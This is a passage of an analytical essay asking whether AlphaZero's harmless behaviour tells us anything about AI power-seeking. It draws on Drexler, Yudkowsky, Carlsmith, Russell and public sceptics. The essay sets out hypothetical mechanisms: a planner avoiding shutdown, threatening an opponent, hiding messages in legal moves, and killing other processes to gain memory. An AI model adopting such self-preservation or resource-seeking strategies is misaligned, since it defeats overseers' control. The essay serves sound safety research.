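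Drexler adds that human-like skills are risky even when nothing is wrong with the system's goals. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with people and to keep conversations going as long as possible. Its effect on a person may last after a conversation ends.

### When gaining resources is a waste of time

Bostrom wrote that agents with a "wide range" of final goals would have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. Drexler points out that a wide range doesn't include every goal, and that Bostrom's argument depends on the agent caring about the future. Google's translator has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent wouldn't change that.

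Suppose a translation service takes two seconds per sentence and could double its speed by spending an hour acquiring a second server. If its goal is to translate one sentence, the hour is wasted, because it could have finished in two seconds. If its goal is to translate as many sentences as possible in a year, the server is worth acquiring, because the service loses 1,800 sentences in the first hour but gains an extra 1,800 in each of the remaining 8,759 hours, or nearly 16 million in total. The system is equally intelligent in both cases, and only the time span of its goal differs. Omohundro's robot, whose goal is to win as many games as it can, is like the service with the year-long goal, while a program that only has to win today's game is more like the service with one sentence to translate.

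But a short goal isn't always enough to limit a system's use of resources. Drexler recalls Minsky's remark that a machine might turn all accessible resources into chess hardware for the sake of one perfect game. A utility function that is bounded in the mathematical sense, meaning that its value stays within fixed limits, doesn't rule this out. AlphaZero's score is bounded in this sense, since no result is better than +1 or worse than −1, but there is still an incentive to get more hardware. If better hardware raises the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9%, and the only alternative is losing, the expected score rises from 0.98 to 0.998.

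Drexler wants to limit which parts of the world count towards the score and for how long, as well as the time and resources the system may use. A chess service with a three-hour clock and one computer can't carry out Minsky's project. But these limits have to hold in practice. If the service could break into other computers in five minutes, it would have almost three hours left to benefit from them. So Drexler states his premise a little too strongly. A short task gives a system much less reason to gain resources, but it doesn't always remove that reason entirely.

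Omohundro argued that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility if it is to avoid pointless losses, which can suggest that every capable system will become a single-minded maximiser. Drexler replies that this condition is very easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets it, as does one that values all outcomes equally. So does a system that acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two choices. Omohundro's traveller, for example, wastes fuel between Memphis, New York and Chicago only by making several trips. A translator can be perfectly rational in this sense with a utility function that covers only the present sentence. Drexler is right that a consistent agent must have some utility function but that the function need not cover much of the world.

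Another commenter under the Slate Star Codex review, who was researching the question for a PhD, similarly argued that a system that gets feedback from the world and can influence it need not be optimizing the world to get better feedback later. Developers can build systems that are myopic in this way. But the commenter thought agency might emerge in systems whose designers never intended it, and called this an extremely important hypothetical.

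Drexler concedes that Bostrom's subgoals would still appear in a world of services. Companies keep useful software running, security services protect it from tampering, and competition pushes everybody towards better hardware. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the word biologists use for the way a plant grows towards light. They come from many separate incentives, and he thinks treating them as the will of one superintelligence would be like attributing a will to the economy. The distinction is reasonable, though an economy can harm people without having a will. Drexler also warns that groups of connected services might develop agent-like behaviour by accident, since evolution produced humans from much simpler ancestors.

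### Optimising away the abilities a task doesn't need

Drexler thinks that strongly optimising an AI system for a bounded task can make it less dangerous. Writers on AI risk often treat strong optimisation as a source of danger, because a system that pushes hard enough towards its objective may find methods nobody wanted. But a car optimised for racing can't carry a busload of passengers, and Drexler likewise expects that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route.

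A simple formula, which is not Drexler's own, shows how penalising the use of computing power can remove abilities that add too little to the work. Suppose developers score a system on S − λC, where S is the quality of its work, C is the computing power it uses and λ is the penalty per unit. An ability that adds 0.1 to quality and uses 5 units raises the score at λ = 0.01, because 0.1 − 0.05 is positive, but lowers it at λ = 0.05, because 0.1 − 0.25 is negative. The ability to plot against the operators adds nothing to a translation, so it lowers the score at any λ above zero. Drexler jokes that optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers can even set λ well above the real cost of computing to remove abilities the task doesn't need.

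AlphaZero has no abilities outside its games mainly because it has never received information about anything else. It can't plan a bank robbery, for instance, without information about banks. Its training formula contributes less to this limit, since it penalises large weights but not computing time, which the researchers fixed at 800 simulations per move. Drexler treats withholding information as a separate kind of control. If developers keep some information out of both the training and the inputs, the system can't use it, and intelligence can only partly make up for the gap. For example, nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

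Withholding information works very well for Go, but Drexler's ideal translator is supposed to know everything, so its safety depends much more on penalizing unnecessary computation. That penalty removes only the abilities that don't help with translation. Translating a con artist's letters takes some understanding of deception, and a general's memoirs some understanding of strategy. Drexler expects the translator to use its computing power only to apply such knowledge to the text, which is probably true while it remains a translator. But somebody could retrain the system to use that knowledge for something else.

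Drexler also wants developers to penalize side effects that matter to people. This is harder than penalizing the use of computing power, because somebody has to decide which side effects matter. He suggests training a separate model to predict what people would think of an event, using news, history, fiction, law and advice columns. A planning system could then use the model to check how people would react to a proposed action. He admits that this wouldn't work for consequences that nobody predicted. The system could still reject a plan whose intended result would horrify people, such as eliminating a disease by killing the patient.

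A bigger problem for the premise is that broad abilities may require few extra resources. Drexler himself describes how Google trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers), no more than the network for a single pair, and performed almost as well as the best single-pair systems. He also describes a much larger translation system whose parts specialised in different kinds of text during training, and takes this as evidence that dividing up the work is efficient. Dividing up the work can be efficient even if broad abilities require few extra resources, but specialised parts inside one general system are not the same as separate services.

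In the 2018 talk, Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea. He asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots. Developers have since found that one objective, predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, covers at least the first two. Language models that start from this training can translate, write software and answer chemistry questions with the same weights. Alexander had explained Drexler's vision by saying that nobody could ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket, but people now ask one model for help with both. Drexler's expectation of separate, specialised systems has held up poorly. His claim about pricing may still be correct, because the companies that built these models mostly wanted broad abilities and had no reason to eliminate them.

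Developers might also keep some abilities that look like agency because they are useful. Alexander notes that people constantly decide where to direct their attention, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and wonders whether systems that can do this will eventually outperform those that can't. AlphaZero does a little of this when it selects which positions to examine next. That choice affects only its search, so a system can direct its own computation without acting on the world, although seeking someone's advice would require contacting them.

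### The risks Drexler expects

Drexler doesn't claim that services are safe in general. He says there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people with advanced services could use them to build a dangerous agent. He expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it. Services could also empower criminals and hostile states, and help companies make products that please people while harming them.

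His worst example is a reinforcement learning system that can read from and write to the internet, and whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a company's share price falling and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. The system lacks almost everything that made the translator look safe. Its goal has no natural end, it acts directly on the world, and it isn't penalized for the damage it causes. Someone could build it on purpose, since some people would like to own a machine that makes unlimited money.

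In the talk, Drexler was more worried about what people would do with powerful AI than about a system seizing power for itself. He pointed out that taking over the world would include overthrowing the Chinese government, probably on the first attempt and despite unknown surveillance and unknown Chinese AI. He thought an intelligent system would see that this was a bad idea. His argument depends on the odds of success in 2018 or soon after, so it gets weaker if one system becomes far more capable than the others. It also has little to do with AlphaZero or the translator, which are supposed to be safe because they have no use for power, however easy it might be to get.

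Alexander suspected that people would eventually build open-ended agents because such agents would be more effective, and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Alexander's review ends without taking a side. According to the review, Drexler hopes that superhuman services will already be in wide use when the first rogue agent appears, so that people can use them to detect it, plan against it and fight it.

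## What a board game leaves out of the world

Drexler needs superhuman systems that stay within their tasks, and AlphaZero certainly stays within chess. The critics' reply is that it has no alternative, since its model of the world contains nothing except chess. In premises, the reply goes roughly like this:

1. A planner can choose only from the actions it can output, and can prefer one to another only because of consequences that its model predicts.
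2. Resisting shutdown, gaining resources and manipulating people are useful because of facts about the real world.
3. AlphaZero's model leaves those facts out, so it could never find such strategies, however well it planned.
4. A planner that could run a company or a war would need a model that includes people, money and computers, so it could find them.

If this is right, the critics would have predicted AlphaZero's good behaviour. They think the danger starts in an open world, an environment that has no complete list of states, actions or rules and that includes the system's own hardware and operators.

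Yudkowsky made most of the points in this argument, though he doesn't mention AlphaZero or Drexler in the pages where he makes them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later combined these points more fully and applied them to DeepMind's game programs by name.

### Logical chess and real-world chess

Yudkowsky's main statements about games are on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *Logical game*, he imagines a universe that consists only of a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. He calls this logical chess. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe, drug, or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces when the opponent isn't looking.

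In Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, Yudkowsky lists ways to win a game that go beyond its formal moves. A player could annoy the opponent, offer them candy to lose, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In the most extreme example, a machine makes badly designed circuits behave as a radio, gets onto a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter agent on the internet. Yudkowsky mentions a partial precedent, an old case in which an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by varying the best ones and testing the results, wired transistors into a radio as part of a clock circuit.

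In *Rich domain*, Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich", relative to human intelligence, to the extent that people can't search through all the best strategies and can't easily use what they know of its workings to put absolute limits on what could happen. Real-world chess is rich in this sense. Logical chess meets the first condition, since nobody can predict all of AlphaZero's best moves. It fails the second because the rules let people rule some things out, such as a bishop that starts on a light square ever reaching a dark one.

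He roughly orders domains by richness, from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and logical Go to real-world tic-tac-toe, and then to the human brain, the internet and the real world. A hard game isn't necessarily a rich domain, since he ranks tic-tac-toe played in a real room above Go played in a universe that contains only Go.

AlphaZero runs on physical chips in a real building, so in one sense it plays chess in the real world, but its search covers only the abstract game. Its model of its surroundings limits its plans, and that model would be just as narrow if somebody installed the program in a bank.

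Yudkowsky also proposes a rule of thumb for superintelligent systems. If a system's options are more complicated than those of a machine that only reports which statements are provable from the standard axioms of mathematics, people should assume at least a one in three chance that they can't anticipate all its strategies. He doesn't derive the number, and AlphaZero isn't a superintelligence in the broad sense he means. He also allows for exceptions. One approach to building safe oracles is to restrict their options until the domain is narrow from the oracle's own perspective, and he thinks the central difficulty is knowing that it is. Programmers know that a chess program's domain is narrow because they wrote the whole domain themselves.

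### What a planner has to be able to predict

In a mailing-list message about Deep Blue, Yudkowsky (1999) attributed its victory over Garry Kasparov to brute force and called the program "an autonomic process that happened to play chess". He takes chess programs more seriously in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, where he describes a program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist, his word for a planner, but only over a narrow domain.

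He illustrates the difference with a trip to the supermarket. A person can make a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and use the prize money to rent a car and drive to buy milk. AlphaZero can follow this chain only as far as winning the game.

Yudkowsky also spells out the assumptions behind the inference that an AI will pursue some subgoal. His example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that prefers outcomes with more paperclips, and the subgoal is making itself smarter. For the inference to hold, the AI must be able to forecast what happens if it improves itself and what happens if it doesn't, the first forecast must contain more paperclips than the second, and the AI must choose its actions by comparing such forecasts. AlphaZero does compare forecasts, but it can't make one about improving itself, so the inference fails at the first step. Yudkowsky's general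 statement, which sums up the critics' reply, is that worrying strategies such as resisting shutdown come from "some degree of consequentialism, combined with some degree of grasping the relevant domains".

He and Nate Soares take much the same view in the material accompanying their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they explain that an AI "wants" something, in their sense, if it reliably steers the world towards some outcome and adapts to obstacles on the way, whether or not it has feelings. By this standard, a chess engine wants a particular outcome on the chessboard. In *The Road to Wanting*, they warn against confusing an AI's aims with those of the people who built it. Deep Blue's engineers wanted fame and promotions at IBM, but Deep Blue's own aims concerned only the chessboard.

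### Six things missing from the board

Yudkowsky's conditions can be used to check what each missing feature would change.

Chess and Go have complete rules, and a planner that has them needs very little else. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go and random moves, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Quanta Magazine, 2018). Nobody has a complete set of rules for the world, so a planner there has reason to experiment, collect data and improve its own model. AlphaZero can't represent the subgoal of improving its model, since no move in its simulator reveals a new rule. If an official let bishops move like knights halfway through a match, it would go on planning with the old rules. But having to learn the rules doesn't by itself make a program plan about anything outside its game. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its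 own model of each game and still plans only about the game.

A program that can act outside a fixed list of moves may be able to gain resources or copy itself. None of AlphaZero's 4,672 outputs moves money or copies a file, and its model has no state that would record either. A fixed list is still weaker protection than it seems, because a series of harmless moves can carry a message. If a player has 30 legal moves each turn, each choice can convey log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, so a 40-move game can convey about 196 bits, enough for 24 characters of ordinary text. In principle, a chess program could spell out a short request to someone watching. Doing so would not help AlphaZero win, because it would have to play worse moves and its model includes nobody who could read the message.

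Hidden facts make spying and deception useful. In chess, Go and shogi, both players see everything on the board, and AlphaZero has no representation of what an opponent believes. It uses the same network to look for its own best moves and its opponent's. So it can't deliberately choose even the mildest trick on Yudkowsky's list, a move that is especially likely to fool a particular opponent. Strong programs do bluff in poker, where cards are hidden, but only about their cards.

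A planner that acts among people can persuade, bribe or threaten them. AlphaZero learned without any people in its games, so it can't represent this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argues that much simpler systems may already do something similar. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks will learn to make their users more predictable, since predictable people are easier to get clicks from. He cites only a magazine article for this, so it is better treated as a plausible mechanism than as a measured effect. If he is right, a system that only chooses the next post can learn to manipulate people, because its outputs reach them and its training score depends on how they respond.

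A board game leaves out the machine playing it, which is the feature Omohundro's argument depends on most. His robot raised its expected score by lowering q, the probability that somebody would unplug it. AlphaZero's model has no equivalent of q, because every line in its search ends in a chess position, never with the computer switched off. So it can't represent protecting itself, keeping its goal or buying a faster chip.

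A system that appears in its own model might also model where its score comes from. Russell (2017) made this point in slides for a conference talk. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning treats the reward as part of the problem, but in a real machine something in the environment has to produce the reward, and the agent can take control of whatever produces it. The slides say that an agent does this, which is too strong. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, later added a note to a review of Russell's book, warning that it is a misconception to treat a reward as the system's goal. Turner thinks, as Drexler does, that rewards mostly shape the system during training. A trained system would take control of its reward only if it had come to plan for the reward itself. AlphaZero never had this option, because ordinary code computed each result from the final position.

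Finally, a board game leaves out what happens after it ends. In the world, later effects give a planner reason to build up money, equipment and influence. AlphaZero's planning stops at the end of the game, so whether a win would pay for more hardware can't affect its choice of moves.

These six features matter to different degrees. MuZero and the poker programs suggest that a planner can handle unknown rules or hidden facts while its planning stays confined to a game. A planner can plan to avoid shutdown only if its model includes the machine and its operators, and if it has some action that affects whether they switch the machine off.

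### Planning without strategic awareness

AlphaZero lacks what Carlsmith, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, calls strategic awareness. He distinguishes this from agentic planning, which is making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A system has strategic awareness if that model is accurate and broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. Carlsmith suggests two test questions: what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off? A strategically aware planner could answer about as well as a human, and would use the same knowledge to make its plans.

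By these definitions AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero are all agentic planners, but Carlsmith says AlphaGo isn't strategically aware, because its models are limited to the Go board. The same goes for AlphaZero. He also thinks self-driving cars lack strategic awareness, though he says he hasn't investigated them. A language model might have the opposite profile, with a lot of knowledge about power that it doesn't use to plan.

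Carlsmith's argument is about systems that combine agentic planning, strategic awareness and advanced capabilities. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. Chess is not one of these tasks, and AlphaZero also lacks strategic awareness, so it has only the first of the three properties.

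Critics make a stronger case when they argue that Go leaves out facts about people and power than when they argue only that the real world is more complicated. A weather model is enormously complicated, but it would have to include some of those facts before it could help a planner avoid being switched off. Strategic awareness also comes in degrees, so a system could acquire it gradually.

Carlsmith isn't certain that developers will need such systems. He thinks people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. For instance, he wasn't sure that DeepMind's StarCraft program did any explicit long-term planning, though one might have expected the game to require it. On the other hand, he points out that training a system on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its situation.

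Russell distinguishes Go from the world differently. In a TED talk, he said that humans had lost on the Go board but that the real world is much bigger and more complicated. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) adds that programmers can state the objective completely on a simulated Go board, but have very little chance of stating everything they care about once a system leaves such an artificial environment. A capable machine with a fixed objective may also take pre-emptive steps to make sure it succeeds. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction.

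According to Turner's review of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, people understand agency in the real world too poorly to talk coherently even about AlphaGo's "purpose". This view is more cautious than Yudkowsky's about crediting game programs with aims. The same caution applies to the defenders' claim that AlphaZero has a safely bounded goal. A safer claim, which anybody can check, is that AlphaZero's training score and search are both about the current game.

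### Could a tree search learn to kill other programs?

If AlphaZero can't represent the other programs on its computer, it seems it could never affect them on purpose. When people argued about this on an AI safety forum, one participant pointed out that chess and Go programs had become superhuman and found creative plans, yet nobody had seen one shut down other processes on its computer to get more resources for its search. The participant thought a theory of goal-directed AI ought to explain this, and that a chess tree search would never discover that it could kill other processes, although an evolutionary algorithm might.

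Another participant replied with a way it could happen in a program like AlphaZero:

1. The search tree grows until the computer runs out of memory, because the programmers set no limit or set it wrongly.
2. The operating system frees memory by killing some process, which may be a different program from the one that used up the memory.
3. The search now has more memory, explores further and plays better for the rest of the game.
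4. Training strengthens whatever led to the better results, so the network learns to search very widely early in the game and more deeply later.

The network would learn a behavior that shuts down other programs without ever learning that those programs exist. The participant compared this to a tic-tac-toe experiment in which an evolved player created such an enormous board that competing programs crashed trying to handle it. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend.

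The two stories make different assumptions about the training signal. If a tree search will never learn to acquire more memory, the score must depend only on the moves, and the computer must only run the calculation. For the search to learn this, the score must depend on how much memory the program gets, and that dependence must reach the part of the program that decides how to search.

AlphaZero's training was much closer to the first story. Each move in a training game got 800 simulations, regardless of how much memory was free. Even storing four numbers for every one of the 4,672 possible moves at 800 positions would take only about 15 million numbers, or 60 megabytes at four bytes each, far too little to exhaust a modern computer's memory. The program also played both sides of each game. Extra memory would have helped both players, so triggering the killing would have given neither side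 a particular advantage over the other.

The participant who told the story acknowledged that AlphaZero's network might not be able to detect the benefit, which could look like noise in its value estimates. But related designs in which the network directly controls how the tree grows might learn the trick. Learning it would be easier still if developers removed the limit on simulations and kept whichever version won the most games against other versions.

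Somebody else suggested that nobody had seen such behaviour because the programs hadn't run for long enough. The sceptic asked how that could work for Deep Blue. It probably couldn't, because more time helps only if something is selecting for the behaviour. With unlimited time, Deep Blue would only search more chess positions, none of which contains another program.

The sceptic also took the memory story as a reason to read code rather than prove theorems about rational agents, since the danger came from details of the operating system and an engineer who noticed it could cap the program's memory. That seems right about chess, provided the engineer notices. But the story still weakens the third premise of the critics' own argument, along with any defence of AlphaZero that depends on what it can represent. Even if a program's model is too narrow for it to plan to affect the outside world,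 training can still select for habits that do affect it. Yudkowsky calls this pseudoconsequentialism, and his main example is natural selection, which produced spiders that spin webs without having any model of flies.

### A chess player that knows the whole world

The defenders have a good answer to much of this: a system can have wide knowledge without having a wide goal. Knowing how banks work, for example, doesn't give anybody a reason to rob one. Drexler's ideal translator knows everything about the world and uses that knowledge only to translate. The sceptic in the forum discussion similarly hoped for a system that builds its own superhuman understanding of the world without pursuing any goal in it.

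To test this answer, suppose developers give a program like AlphaZero an accurate model of the entire world, including its own computer and operator, but score it only on the result of one game of chess. The program's behavior would depend on how it uses the model.

If a chess program with information about the wider world still searches only through chess positions, that information never affects its moves, even if the program can describe how to bribe a referee. This is the strongest form of the defenders' case. The program contains information about power but isn't strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, because it doesn't use that information to plan.

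Now suppose the program can still output only chess moves, but uses the whole model to predict who will win the actual game. One move wins 70% of the time if the game continues, but looks so odd that there is a 20% chance the operator will think the program has broken and switch it off, which counts as a loss. Another move wins 60% of the time and worries nobody. The first is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the second 0.6, so the program picks the second. AlphaZero would pick the first. The new program gives up some chess strength to avoid being switched off, though it has no goal beyond this game and no output except legal moves. This is harmless here, because the program just plays a more ordinary move. But it has adopted Omohundro's first subgoal, even though only the scope of its predictions changed.

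If the developers also let the program send messages and run commands, it can consider most of Yudkowsky's list. It still has no use for money next year, but if a threatening message to its opponent would raise its chance of winning today, nothing in its score counts against sending it. So the defenders are right that knowledge doesn't widen a program's goal, but a program with a narrow goal could still use a wide range of means to reach it. Experiments can test whether real systems behave like this, and researchers have since given language models games to win.

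Developers could avoid a lot of this by scoring the program on logical chess. They would ask for the best move in a position and have separate code judge the answer by the rules alone. Frightening the opponent or reassuring the operator wouldn't improve a move's score. The program might still find a better answer with more computing power, as in Minsky's story, so the developers would also have to limit its resources in a way it couldn't get around.

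A chess program optimises only within the concepts its designers give it, which is much harder to achieve for other tasks. One participant in the forum discussion thought such a system seemed easy to make. Another doubted that specifying the concepts would be much easier than specifying the right objective, and knew of no fundamental progress even on a system that maximises the number of diamonds in the physical universe. The sceptic agreed that the chess method wouldn't work for diamonds, since chess is an imaginary universe that programmers can write down in full, but thought a similar restriction might work for a system that only builds an understanding of the world.

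Carlsmith, drawing on a suggestion from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes how developers might still end up with the riskier kind of system. Many useful tasks have little training data, so the most efficient method may be to train planners with a broad understanding of how the world works and then fine-tune them for each task. The task could be as narrow as Drexler would like, but if it is to find a cure for a disease, developers can't score the result on a formal model of the patient.

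## How much AlphaZero's good behaviour can prove

Both sides accept that AlphaZero has never resisted a shutdown or tried to get more chips. They disagree about what this is evidence for. A fact supports one hypothesis over another only if the first made it more likely, so it helps to write the hypotheses down:

- The sweeping claim: every superhuman planner seeks resources beyond its task, such as money, more computers or control of its own off switch.
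- The open-world claim: planners do this once their models and actions reach the outside world, even if their tasks are bounded.
- The bounded-task claim: a bounded task prevents it even then.

Yudkowsky's position is closest to the open-world claim and Drexler's to the bounded-task claim, though neither puts it this flatly.

### A calculation with made-up numbers

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose someone initially gives the sweeping claim a probability of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each. If the sweeping claim is true, the chance of a harmless AlphaZero is only 0.01, which allows for the program having tried something that nobody noticed. If either of the other two is true, a harmless AlphaZero is certain, because its model and its actions are limited to the board.

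Bayes' theorem then gives the new probabilities. Each is the starting probability times the chance of what happened under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of the three products, which is 0.802.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a harmless AlphaZero | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping claim | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | about 0.0025 |
| Open-world claim | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | about 0.499 |
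| Bounded-task claim | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | about 0.499 |

So AlphaZero all but refutes the sweeping claim. Even someone who began 90% sure of it, and split the remaining 10% evenly between the other two claims, would end up about 8% sure. But AlphaZero gives no reason to favour either of those two claims over the other, and they are the ones people still argue about. The calculation multiplies both by 1, so their ratio stays the same whatever the starting numbers, and a thousand more harmless chess programs wouldn't change it.

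To tell the two claims apart, researchers need a case where the predictions differ, such as a planner that knows about the outside world, can act on it, and has a bounded task. One such test would be better evidence for choosing between the claims than the whole history of computer chess. Suppose the planner has a 30% chance of behaving well if the open-world claim is true, and a 95% chance if the bounded-task claim is true. If the claims start out equally likely, good behaviour in one test would change their probabilities to 24% and 76%, while bad behaviour would change them to about 93% and 7%.

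The list also leaves out some possibilities, such as that planners rarely seek extra resources even with open-ended tasks in the real world. AlphaZero can't be evidence against that view either, or evidence for it over the open-world claim.

### Did anyone believe the sweeping claim?

Omohundro limited his warning about the chess robot to sufficiently powerful systems, and Bostrom wrote of a wide range of goals, not all goals. Refuting a more sweeping claim would achieve little if nobody held it, but people do make such claims when talking to journalists.

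Russell, for example, said in a *Vanity Fair* interview that a machine given "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence, and that a coffee-fetching robot would kill anyone who threatened it on the way. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, pasted the passage into a 2019 Facebook argument with Russell and others, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves.

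Russell gave a much more careful version in that argument. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists an agent's possible situations and actions, the probability of each result and the rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A "human" in the model switches the agent off with probability p, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − p if it doesn't, so it presses the button however small p is, even though it has no emotions or survival instinct.

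Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. This risk is easy to add to the model. If pressing the button has a probability r of failure, the agent presses it only when r is less than p. With p at 0.01 and r at 0.2, pressing is worth 0.8 and leaving the button alone is worth 0.99. Russell correctly answered that he had only said what was optimal in the model as he defined it, but Zador was right that the result depends on that definition.

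Russell had to put the human and the button into his model. AlphaZero's environment contains neither, so his own mathematics implies that AlphaZero will be harmless. Stated carefully, his argument is a version of the open-world claim. Turner makes a related complaint in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*. He finds the exchange confused and thinks the debaters should have asked how probable power-seeking is in a given environment.

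Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, has come about as close as anyone to making the sweeping claim. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), a reporter asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. AlphaZero might count as a counterexample, since it will give up a piece now to reach a better position later. But Hinton could say that this isn't creating subgoals in his sense, or that AlphaZero isn't sufficiently intelligent. If "sufficiently intelligent" includes understanding one's own situation, his view is the same as the open-world claim.

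A starting probability of 0.2 for the sweeping claim is therefore generous. Taken literally, it is mostly a thing people say in interviews.

### What the public sceptics said about games

Public sceptics about AI takeover often mention game programs, but in their own texts they mostly don't infer from AlphaGo's harmlessness that AI in general is harmless.

LeCun wrote in 2016 that people could already buy a $30 toy that would beat them at chess, and that programs played Go better than most humans (the whole post is reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). He used these examples to argue that if someone built a malevolent general AI, a narrow AI built only to destroy it would win, because the narrow one wouldn't have to spend resources on taking over the world. LeCun marked the post as not really serious. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, took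 that to cover the proposed duel but not the dismissal of the risk. He answered that the people LeCun was criticising were worried about harmless-sounding goals that give a system harmful subgoals, not about malevolence.

LeCun repeated the duel in the 2019 argument, this time without the disclaimer. His reason was that "specialized machines always beat general ones". AlphaZero fits this claim awkwardly. Its general learning method beat programs that experts had built specifically for chess and shogi, although each trained copy of AlphaZero specialized in one game.

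*Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun and Zador wrote for Scientific American, argues that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and that AI systems haven't been through natural selection. It doesn't mention game programs. According to ThePrint, LeCun has since said that machines will want to dominate only if people hardwire that desire into them.

That argument works against the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power, but it doesn't address Russell's coffee robot example, which doesn't depend on such a lust. LeCun replied that the robot's drive to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. This is a form of the bounded-task claim, but it covers only the time after the task, and Russell's robot presses the button before then. For the period before delivery, LeCun relied on engineers adding safeguards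 to the objective, since leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes. Russell thought the record was against LeCun on this point, because Facebook itself had maximised clicks for years before deciding that this was the wrong objective.

The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to using game programs as evidence of safety. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he lists programs that win at *Jeopardy!*, Go and Atari games among the achievements of the 2010s, and remarks that none has made a move towards taking over the lab or enslaving its programmers. But he also calls each of them an idiot savant that can't cope with the slightest change in a game's scoring rules. If they are that limited, their failure to take over the lab is very weak evidence of safety.

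Pinker's main argument doesn't depend on game programs. He made it in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal itself comes from somewhere else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is nearly the same claim. So Pinker and Bostrom agree that a brilliant machine needn't want power for its own sake, but they disagree about whether it would want power as a means.

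Pinker says that a machine clever enough to rewire human brains would also be clever enough to understand what its instructions meant. For example, someone who asks a robot to "grab the waiter" doesn't want it to lift him over its head. This fits badly with Pinker's first point, that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, because a machine could understand what people meant without wanting to do it. Pinker also expects developers to test a system before giving it control of anything important. His argument therefore depends less on the bounded-task claim than on the claim that developers will choose and test goals well. AlphaZero offers little support for the latter, because its designers could write down the whole goal of chess.

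In the lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni drew a two-by-two table of intelligence and autonomy. His example of high autonomy and low intelligence was teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. He gave AlphaGo high intelligence but almost no autonomy, because it can only choose its next move. It can't decide to play a different game, and it doesn't even know that it won. Etzioni thought the danger came from autonomy. Computer viruses are stupid but do a lot of damage because they copy themselves from machine to machine, and AI weapons frightened him because they might kill without a human decision.

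This is quite close to the critics' position, although it sounds reassuring. Etzioni thought AlphaGo was safe because it couldn't act outside Go, and he wanted an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system. Nothing in his table implies that a system with high intelligence and high autonomy would be safe if its task were bounded. He was optimistic mainly because he thought such systems were far away. In a 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he agreed that AI could possibly spell doom over a thousand years or more, but put the existential risks decades if not centuries off. He also pointed out that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it. Language models now do this routinely, and people connect them to tools that let them act, so much of his reassurance no longer holds.

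### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

People have also used the Go programs as evidence about how fast AI will improve. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's institute collected the argument in a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, they drew opposite conclusions from it.

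Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge about each field and special components from many companies, which would stop any one system from getting far ahead of the rest. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessors, used no human games, ran on four of Google's AI chips and became superhuman after three days of self-play. Centuries of human Go knowledge turned out to be unnecessary, and discarding it made the program better. Go programs had also gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

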